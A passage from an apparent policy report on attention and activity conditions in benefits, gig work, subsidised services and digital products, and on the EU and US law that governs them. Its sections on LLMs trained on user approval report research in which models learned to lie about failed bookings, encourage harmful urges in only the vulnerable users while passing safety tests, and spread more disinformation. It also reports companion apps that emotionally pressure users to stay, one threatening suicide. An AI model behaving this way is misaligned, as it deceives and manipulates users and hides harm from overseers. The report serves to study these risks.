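Supporters doubt that the paperwork is much of an obstacle. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he was "not buying it" when critics called it too cumbersome. Recent experience with SNAP, the US food assistance programme, suggests that it can be an obstacle. The same 2025 law extended SNAP's existing work requirement to more people. Enrolment fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than the CBO had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which officials there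 blamed on the state's struggle to put the new requirements in place. Some of the national fall may have other causes, but it is hard to believe that half of Arizona's recipients stopped qualifying in 14 months.

### Attendance photographs in rural India

India's rural employment guarantee offered every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Parliament voted in December 2025 to replace it with a scheme offering 125 days. From January 2023, the government required supervisors at most worksites to photograph the workers twice a day with an app, the National Mobile Monitoring System, which recorded the time and place. The government wanted to stop local officials and contractors from claiming wages for people who had never turned up, a long-standing problem.

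A photograph can show that people were at the site, but it is a poor measure of their work. The programme already had a better one, because wages usually depended on how much a worker had done, such as the volume of earth dug, which an engineer measured. A labourer who started at dawn to avoid the heat and finished by late morning still had to stay, or come back, for the afternoon photograph. If the upload failed, the worker could lose the day's wage even though the finished ditch could still be inspected.

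The photographs did not stop the cheating either. In July 2025 the Ministry of Rural Development reported that supervisors had used the app to upload irrelevant pictures, photograph old photographs, and record more workers than the picture showed. It ordered village-level staff to check every image by hand. Honest workers still depended on a supervisor with a working phone and a signal, and they carried the risk of a failed upload.

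### The subsidised phone that must be used

Lifeline, a US programme, takes $9.25 a month off the phone or internet bill of people on low incomes. Some companies use the subsidy to offer a free basic mobile plan. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, requires customers on these free plans to use the service at least once every 30 days. If a customer does not, the company must warn them and then cut them off unless they use the service within another 15 days. The FCC shortened the initial period from 60 days to 30 in 2016.

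This condition fits its purpose much better than India's photographs do, because a subsidy for an unused phone is wasted. It exempts customers who pay a monthly bill, which is sensible because people rarely pay for a phone they don't want. Other customers can meet it very easily by making a call, sending a text, using data or telling the company they want to keep the service.

The remaining false failures are people who benefit from having a phone even when they don't use it. An elderly person may keep one only for emergencies, and someone in hospital for six weeks may miss both the deadline and the warning. People who lose their number could also miss a call from an employer or a benefits office.

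The worst abuse the condition has exposed was by a company, Sprint, which agreed in 2020 to pay $200 million to settle an FCC investigation into claims that it had collected subsidies for about 885,000 customers who were not using the service. Since the companies receive the money, the FCC could prevent much of the waste by withholding payment for idle months, while letting customers keep their numbers for longer.

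### Sleep apnoea machines that report their use

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing while they sleep. The usual treatment is a machine that keeps the airway open by blowing air through a mask. Many patients find the mask uncomfortable and give up. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, rents the machine for the patient. It continues paying after the first three months only if the patient has used the machine for at least four hours a night on 70 percent of nights within a period of 30 consecutive days, and a doctor confirms that the symptoms have improved.

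The machine's log is a very good measure of use because it records whether someone is breathing through the mask. Breathing through the mask matters far more to the outcome of treatment than keystrokes do to a contract analyst's work. Doctors also want the data because it shows when a mask is leaking.

The threshold is less convincing.

| Use in 30 days | Total hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours on 21 nights | 84 | Pass |
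| 3.5 hours on 30 nights | 105 | Fail |
| 8 hours on 20 nights | 160 | Fail |

The patient in the last row had nearly twice as much treatment as the one in the first. Four hours has no special medical importance either. Weaver and colleagues (2007, *Sleep*) found that patients' own ratings of their sleepiness improved little beyond four hours of treatment a night, but their daily functioning kept improving up to about seven and a half hours.

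Patients who fail can try again, but they need another doctor's visit and a new sleep test in a laboratory. That is a considerable burden for someone whose only problem was a mask that didn't fit. Medicare already asks a doctor whether the treatment is helping, and it would lose little by giving that answer more weight when a patient falls just short of the required hours of use.

### Notice, hearings and the courts

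People who receive public benefits in the United States have procedural rights that Uber's drivers and Prolific's survey participants lack. The main source is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by welfare recipients in New York City. The Supreme Court ruled that the government must offer recipients a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they contest the decision. The government must give the recipient notice with reasons and a chance to answer the evidence in person before an impartial decision-maker.

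The Court later limited the principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), holding that the government could stop disability payments before giving a full hearing. Courts now weigh the importance of the benefit to the person, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Error rates are therefore legally relevant, and a court has reason to demand more protection when a check often fails people who comply.

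Federal Medicaid regulations adopt the *Goldberg* standard. An enrollee who asks for a hearing before coverage is due to end generally stays covered until the decision, although a state may try to recover the cost if the enrollee loses. Applicants can also have a hearing, but they have no coverage to keep while they wait.

These rights help only people who know they are about to lose something. McCreary said he learned from a hospital that he was uninsured, and a person who has moved may never see the notice. A hearing also tests only whether the state applied the condition correctly. An enrollee who worked 80 hours can win by proving it, but one who worked 79 hours for low pay will lose, even if the threshold is unfair.

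Opponents of Arkansas's policy therefore challenged the waiver that allowed it. In *Gresham v. Azar*, a federal judge struck down the government's approval of the waiver in March 2019, and an appeals court unanimously agreed in February 2020. The courts found that the health secretary had not properly considered how many people would lose medical coverage, which Congress had created Medicaid mainly to provide. The government's stated aims of improving health and making people independent did not make up for that omission. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the Biden administration withdrew the approval, and in 2022 the Court set aside the lower courts' judgments because there was nothing left to decide.

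That argument is much weaker now because Congress has made community engagement a condition of coverage. The new lawsuits challenge how the administration interprets the law. In June 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia sued over the federal rule, mainly over its treatment of medically frail people, according to KFF's *States Sue CMS Over Medicaid Work Requirements Rule* (2026). Minemyer (2026), in *Medical groups, city of Columbus sue to challenge final Medicaid work requirements*, reported a second suit in September by doctors' organisations, individual enrollees and the city of Columbus, Ohio. The medical groups told a federal court in Maryland that the rule burdens health care providers and breaks the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make regulations, as Law360's *Medical Orgs Target Rule On Medicaid Work 'Frailty' Exclusion* reported. If they win, more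 people like McCreary may be able to show they are exempt, but the 80-hour requirement will remain for everyone else.

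## How AI systems that maximise engagement could entrench these conditions

Congress wrote Medicaid's 80-hour threshold into law, and changing it would take another vote. A company that sets its own engagement condition can leave the threshold to an optimiser, which is software, usually based on machine learning, that adjusts its choices to raise a measured score. If the score is minutes of attention, the optimiser will keep raising the threshold as long as the extra minutes from people who stay outweigh the minutes lost when others leave. The more people need the service, the fewer will leave, and the higher the threshold can go.

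### A model of how much attention a provider can demand

The following model is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it against data.

A provider offers a service to anyone who gives it *a* minutes of attention a day. Each minute costs the user *c*, here 5 cents. The service is worth *v* dollars a day more to the user than their best alternative, and the user stays if *v* is at least *ca*. Values of *v* are spread evenly across users from a lowest value, *L*, up to $4. The provider sets the same *a* for everyone and chooses it to maximise the total attention it collects.

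Take a service that some people hardly need, such as a game, so that *L* is 0. The people who leave are those who value it at less than 0.05*a* dollars, which is a share of *a*/80. The attention collected per original user is therefore

*a*(1 − *a*/80).

This rises until *a* reaches 40 minutes, where its slope, 1 − *a*/40, is zero. Forty minutes cost a user $2, so half of the users leave.

For an essential service, suppose that even the person who needs it least would lose $3 a day without it. Everyone stays as long as the demand costs no more than $3, so up to 60 minutes the provider collects one more minute per user for every minute it adds. Beyond 60 minutes the share who stay is 4 − 0.05*a*, and the attention collected is

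*a*(4 − 0.05*a*).

The slope is now 4 − 0.1*a*, which is −2 at 60 minutes and keeps falling as *a* increases. Going past 60 minutes loses more attention than it gains, so the provider stops at 60 and nobody leaves.

| Lowest value of the service, per day | Demand that collects the most attention | Users who leave | Average loss per original user, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 minutes | 50% | $1.50 |
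| $1 | 40 minutes | 33% | $1.83 |
| $2 | 40 minutes | None | $2.00 |
| $3 | 60 minutes | None | $3.00 |

The last column combines the burden of attention on people who stay with the value lost by people who leave. Users of the essential service lose twice as much as users of the game, yet the provider's records show no departures. A manager who relies on cancellations to judge whether the condition is too harsh would see none at either 10 or 60 minutes. Cancellations would appear only if the provider went past the level that collects the most attention. At 65 minutes, a quarter of users would leave and the attention collected would drop to 49 minutes per original user, so the optimiser would return to 60.

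A provider that could set a separate demand for each person could collect even more by asking everyone for the most they would tolerate. Even for the game, it would collect 40 minutes per original user instead of 20. Nobody would leave, but nobody would be better off with the game than without it.

The model treats each minute as equally burdensome for everyone, though an hour is harder for a single parent to spare than for a student with a free evening. It assumes that people know what the service is worth to them and that using it doesn't become a habit. It leaves out laws, the reactions of rival providers and checks that wrongly fail people. It also assumes that the provider gains from attention, whereas a benefits office can save money when people drop out.

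### Recommender systems

In the model, the optimiser always finds the most profitable demand. Real optimisers also find profitable strategies that nobody designed, and some of these are good for users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment at Netflix in which better recommendations increased how many hours and days people watched and how many different titles they played. The system had replaced some hits with less famous titles that suited the viewer better, so rising engagement does not prove manipulation.

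A recommender can also make a temporary change last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a content moderation campaign intended to do social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged what it showed them, which made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. An engagement condition might have a similar lasting effect, because whatever people do to satisfy it becomes data about what they like. The likes that TikTok Lite paid for could easily have skewed a recommender's data in this way.

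### Language models trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when harmful behaviour earns a higher score than honest behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers retrained it to produce more replies that users liked and fewer that they disliked, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

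In one set of conversations, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted this. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another set, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

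In the most worrying result, only 2 percent of the simulated users in these therapy-style conversations rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them from background details. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The model scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

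Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, made little difference in the therapy conversations but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying but still steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

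Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and chose situations in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also increased in models from another family, including one more than three times as large, so the result does not depend on one particular model. The study shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

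In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each task, a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages and the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

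| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Most rates rose, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, 189 percent, but it was rare to begin with. Disinformation became less common in Llama's posts.

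El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. Misrepresentation had increased by only about one pitch in 300, far too little to explain that gain, so the model had mostly become more persuasive in other ways.

### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Studies of commercial products are closer to real life but show less about causes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant. A language model chatted briefly with each app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent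 on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

The researchers tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
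|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretending to hold the user back by force | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claim that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained the extra time after the hint, and anger led people to send more messages after all five kinds of pressure. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite. An optimiser that counts messages would count even "I really have to leave now" as engagement.

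De Freitas and colleagues did not examine how the companies trained their systems, so it is unclear whether the apps' pressure on users who try to leave comes from optimisation, written instructions or imitation of human conversation. How often this happens is also uncertain. In data from other chatbots, between 12 and 23 percent of conversations included a goodbye. If the five apps were similar, the pressure would affect roughly 4 to 9 percent of their conversations. People who chat for longer say goodbye more often, so the most attached users probably face this pressure most often.

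Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour in longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were aged 18 to 25, and most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common this is.

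Other evidence is more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. In a sample dialogue from the safety test *CompanionSafe* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite let the user leave without protest.

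An app that begs users to stay would impose an engagement condition if it also withheld something from those who left early. Begging alone does not impose one, because users can close the app and still come back the next day. None of these studies describes an app that withholds something in this way, but the experiment shows why a company might be tempted to do so.

### Pay that adjusts to the worker

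A gig platform can change what it offers each worker, much as the provider in the model could set a separate demand for each user. If the platform could work out the least each worker would accept, it could pay exactly that, and nobody would quit.

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) argues that ride-hailing companies already do something like this. Algorithmic wage discrimination means paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, supply and demand. It includes deciding who gets which job, since this also affects hourly pay. Dubal compares this to price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer as much as it thinks they will pay.

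Dubal's *The House Always Wins* draws on nine years of fieldwork among drivers. One driver, Domingo, was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. In some weeks Uber offered him no bonus while his friends got one. Uber pays the bonus and also decides who gets the next trip, and a driver in Domingo's position cannot check whether it ever holds trips back to save money.

Uber rejects the accusation. It told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and does not consider their acceptance rate or past trips when it calculates fares. Lyft called Dubal's paper biased. Uber's statement covers only fares, but Dubal's definition also covers bonuses and the allocation of work, which Uber openly influences through its reward tiers.

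The clearest evidence that a platform can profit by tying pay to activity comes from *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2023), a study of a large, unnamed ride-hailing company in Asia. Its drivers earn points for the hours they work, and more at certain times of day. Those with the most points over the last 30 days get priority for nearby trips. Fares are the same for all drivers, but those with priority earn 8 percent more per hour because they wait less and their passengers cancel less often. Differences in where or how fast people drove did not explain the gap.

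The company shows drivers their score and how to raise it, but the rule still makes flexible hours expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that without the rule, about a tenth of drivers would switch to more flexible schedules and the company would at first lose 12 percent of its revenue.

In 2023 Uber gave up fixed pay formulas and began to calculate fares and pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the change using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, obtained under data protection law. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards, counting time spent waiting. Their average hourly earnings, across all 114, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The drivers were volunteers, and demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time, so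 Binns and colleagues do not claim that the new system caused the fall. They also did not test whether Uber tailored pay to individuals.

*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2025) compares places in the United States that Uber switched to algorithmic pay at different times. In its preliminary results, the switch lowered average earnings per trip and made pay more personalised, but it also made matching between drivers and passengers more efficient. Passengers might therefore gain from a system that leaves many drivers worse off.

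The practice may be moving beyond gig work. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reports an audit of 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. It suggests that employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail now use automated monitoring to set pay. But an audit of vendors is weak evidence of what their customers do, since a hospital can buy software and not use all of its features.

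### How a condition could become permanent

Nobody has documented an AI system that tightened an engagement condition on an essential service until people could not escape it. Parts of this process have happened separately, and a condition could become hard to remove in several ways.

People who fail or give up can disappear from the data that the provider uses to judge the condition. Suppose that in the essential service from the model, a gaze tracker records only two of every three minutes for 5 percent of users, perhaps because of their glasses. To be credited with 60 minutes they must watch for 90, which costs them $4.50 a day. The service is worth less than that to each of them, so they all leave. The provider still collects an average of 57 minutes per original user. To keep everyone, it would have to cut the requirement to 40 minutes, so an optimiser would let them leave. Afterwards,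 every remaining user passes easily, and if the provider surveyed current users about their satisfaction, it would find no problem with the tracker.

This example is hypothetical, but averages that cover only the people present at the time do hide losses. In the British Uber data, drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who joined before it, so the overall average was higher than the average for long-standing drivers. A provider could avoid this mistake by tracking everyone who started, including those who left.

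A measure can also stop working once people gain from changing its value. This is well documented. Uber and Lyft, for example, raised New York's utilisation rate by locking drivers out. An optimiser can exploit a flawed measure faster than a manager could, and may find a flaw that no manager had noticed. A system that an employer trained to raise recorded activity might learn to assign work that involves a lot of typing ahead of tasks such as reading a contract carefully. That is conjecture, but it would require only the kind of training that Williams and colleagues used.

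Institutions can come to depend on a condition after they build it into their software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* points out that algorithmic pay usually consists of thresholds, automatic deductions and eligibility flags inside ordinary payroll and scheduling systems, rather than a separate tool. An employer that wanted to stop docking idle time might first have to find the rule, then find someone who could judge the work without it. How often employers run into this difficulty is unknown.

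The Asian ride-hailing company illustrates how short-term losses can discourage change. The estimated total loss to the company, its drivers and its passengers from ending priority by hours was 7 percent in the short term, but 1.4 percent after fares adjusted. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results would mainly see the short-term loss.

### AI agents that pass attention checks

Attention checks in surveys were meant partly to keep out bots. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites several studies in which AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, passed ordinary checks. According to one company, they did about as well as typical participants. An agent would probably have done better than Ana did on her two checks.

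Human participants use AI too. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34 percent of people on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. A participant who does this may have read every word, but the researcher still doesn't get the participant's own answer, which is what they paid for.

If organisations can no longer use questions to confirm that a person is present, they may start to ask for a face scan, a fingerprint or live video of the eyes. People would then risk errors in face matching and gaze tracking to collect a fee of two pounds. This is plausible but remains conjecture.

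Checks can work without biometric data. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98 percent of people on Prolific passed a video attention check, compared with 17 percent of AI agents. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers solved a visual puzzle designed to stop bots. Blind people would need an alternative to both checks.

As agents get better at passing the check and people do not, people will make up a larger share of those it rejects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 survey entries come from agents. At the pass rates from the video test, the check would reject about 42 agents and 19 people. If agents learned to pass 60 percent of the time, it would reject 20 agents and the same 19 people, so about half of the rejections would be wrong. Researchers would then have good reason to look for another method, such as biometrics.

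### What could prevent this

Competition is the most obvious protection. In the model, suppose a rival offers an alternative with no attention requirement, which reduces the original service's value above the outside option by $2 a day for everyone. Values then range from $1 to $2 instead of $3 to $4, and the demand that collects the most attention falls from 60 minutes to 20. Competition does not protect people in this way if the rival imposes the same condition, or if they have only one electricity supplier or benefits office.

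Competition also discourages only the tactics that users notice and dislike. De Freitas and colleagues found that emotional pressure made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. But people stayed longest when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, and only 4 percent of those who carried on after the hint reacted badly. Competition might therefore eliminate the needy and coercive tactics but leave the most effective one. In El and Zou's experiment, competition for the audience's approval made most of the problems worse.

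Companies can train their systems to keep users for years instead of minutes. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which trains a system on simulated engagement, acknowledges that others could use such methods to encourage addiction and says that it aims at long-term satisfaction. This is an improvement for a game or a companion app, because annoyed users eventually leave, but it does much less for an essential service. In the model, retention is perfect at every demand from zero to 60 minutes, so rewarding a system for retention would not favour 10 minutes over 60. That would require a measure of how users are doing, which is harder to collect than a count of those who remain.

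Automatic verification could make conditions easier to meet, as Nebraska's matching of payroll records did for people with regular wages. Easier checks help people most when the provider does not set the threshold and so cannot respond by asking for more. Medicaid's 80-hour requirement stays the same however easy the hours are to prove. In the model, however, halving the cost of each minute to 2.5 cents would lead the provider to demand 120 minutes instead of 60, so users would still lose $3 a day.

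The strongest objection to this worry is that people choose what an optimiser maximises. Flourish and PolyBuzz are both AI chat apps, but PolyBuzz pressured users at the end of a chat most of the time, while Flourish never did. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and was the only one of the six apps without paid extras, so its owners had less to gain from longer sessions. Companies with more to gain may choose differently, although bans on some manipulative AI limit their choice.

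The choice of objective matters more than later corrections. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations but kept rewarding approval, the model learned a subtler way to get approval. A limit on the time a provider can demand is harder to get around. If the provider of the essential service could ask for no more than 20 minutes a day, each user would lose $1 instead of $3, even though none of them could afford to leave.

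## What consumer and data protection law says

No general rule in EU or US law limits how many minutes of attention a company can demand from an adult. A company may usually turn away someone who will not watch its advertisements, just as it may turn away someone who will not pay. At least in the EU, it is harder to justify turning away someone who refuses to let a camera check that they are watching, because the check uses personal data.

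### When consent counts as free

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that tracks a customer's eyes with a camera needs a legal ground. It can argue that the processing is necessary for its contract with the customer, or it can ask for consent, which is valid only if the customer gives it freely. Under Article 7(4), courts and regulators must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. For example, a navigation app can refuse drivers who withhold their location, because it needs the location to give directions, but it does not need to film their eyes.

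Article 7(4) stops short of a ban, and the argument since has been about what a company must offer people who refuse. In July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that users must be able to refuse data uses that the contract does not require "without being obliged to refrain entirely from using the service" (quoted in Alliance Digitale's *Feedback paper on the European Data Protection Boards stakeholders event*, 2025). The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

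IAPP's *Pay, OK or a third way* points out that the Court did not explain the fee. A few months later the Irish regulator barred Meta from relying on contractual necessity or legitimate interest to justify behavioural advertising, which selects ads by tracking what people do. That left only consent, and Meta then gave Europeans a choice between accepting the tracking and paying a monthly subscription.

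The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, examined such offers by large platforms in an opinion (EDPB, 2024). It concluded that a fee must not be so high that it effectively prevents a free choice, and that people who neither consent nor pay may suffer a detriment if they lose the service, especially one with a prominent role. On this reasoning, the alternatives a person has affect whether their consent is valid. In its summary, the EDPB says that offering only a paid alternative should not be the default. It wants companies that charge a fee to consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses less personal data or none.

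The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to a handful of very large "gatekeeper" companies, goes further. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta had breached the DMA and fined it €200 million for not providing a service that relied on less personal data (Digital Policy Alert). The decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had two choices (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*). Meta then added a third option with less personalised ads, and the European Commission (2025) announced that the company would present a revised choice to users in January 2026.

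Critics doubt that the revision is enough. The consumer federation BEUC (2026) had complained that the first version of the third option appeared late in the screen sequence and in non-neutral language. It also called Meta's response to the Commission's decision minor. Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), which two privacy groups also signed, urged the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments. Draft guidelines from October 2025 on how the DMA and the GDPR interact also question "pay or accept" models, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*.

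Everyone in this dispute assumes that people who pay nothing will see ads. Even the free version that the EDPB recommends includes them. The GDPR therefore gives people a fairly strong right to refuse tracking, but not the ads themselves.

### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a day's wages or a phone connection would probably qualify, but losing a life in a game would not. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

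The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 broadly. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), it held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A vendor that sells attention scores might therefore fall under the article even though its customers impose the consequences. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

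Companies can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in several Uber deactivations had been little more than symbolic.

These rights help someone who watched the advertisement but whom the camera wrongly recorded as looking away. They do much less for someone who refuses to watch, because the software's result is correct and a human reviewer would reach the same one.

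In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions supported simplifying the rules but raised serious concerns about the wider package.

### The AI Act's bans and its high-risk list

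Two bans in the AI Act could apply to an engagement condition. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

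A company that openly demands 20 minutes of viewing has not deceived anyone, so the first ban would rarely apply. The ban fits somewhat better when an AI companion invents reasons for the user to stay, though a regulator would still have to show significant harm. The second ban could apply to a system that identifies people in debt and demands more of them. According to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025), the Commission's guidelines recommend judging each case in context, so companies have little certainty about what is banned.

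The Act permits high-risk systems but regulates them. These are the listed uses closest to engagement conditions:

| Field | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admissions, assessing learning, detecting forbidden behaviour in tests |
| Work | Recruiting, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance |
| Benefits and essential services | Public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits and services; private credit scoring |

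Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, test and declare their accuracy, and design them so people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The accuracy duty could help buyers of exam software by giving them more information than the vendor's advertising does. But nothing in the list limits the threshold, so an employer could comply fully and still dock pay after two minutes without a keystroke, unless labour law prohibited it. The list also leaves out most private services. The Act's recital on essential services mentions telecommunications because a credit score can decide who gets a phone contract. A phone company does not make that kind of decision when it uses AI to check whether customers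 watched an ad.

### Unfair practices and addictive design in the EU

EU consumer law has so far dealt mainly with spending. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that mislead or pressure people into a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The law firm Osborne Clarke argues in *Digital Regulation* that merely urging users to stay online longer than they intended does not directly count as influencing such a decision. Authorities therefore must build a separate case against each design.

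On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The draft states that continuing to use a service is itself a transactional decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this as a clarification. The draft and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

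The draft treats manipulative design more severely than addictive design. It bans ten manipulative tricks outright, including pop-ups that nag people and pre-ticked extras, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. For features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and engagement streaks, Article 17 mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes this decision and notes that, among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted people to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, which campaigned for the law, but the article's comparison with cookie banners is a fair warning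 about relying on settings.

An off switch also does little good if people lose the service when they use it. The draft bans conduct that undermines its digital fairness rules, and a court might apply that ban to a company that cut off everyone who disabled autoplay. It is less clear that the ban would stop a company from giving those users fewer features, as ChatGPT's free plan does to people who switch off ads.

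None of this is law yet. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that Parliament and the member states will discuss the proposal, which would allow fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, which *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes as a short time to redesign so many interfaces.

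Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Instagram and Facebook in breach of the Digital Services Act for designs that encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults. The same law ended TikTok Lite's rewards. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists the features as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta can respond to the preliminary finding, which is not a ruling.

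### The American unfairness test

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair practices. Under the test Congress set, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

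A few minutes of unwanted advertising does little harm to one person, but the FTC's policy since 1980 has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Lost time can also count toward an injury, as in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), where a federal appeals court included the time and trouble people had spent recovering stolen money. That ruling does not establish that time spent watching an ad is an injury when the viewer agreed to it.

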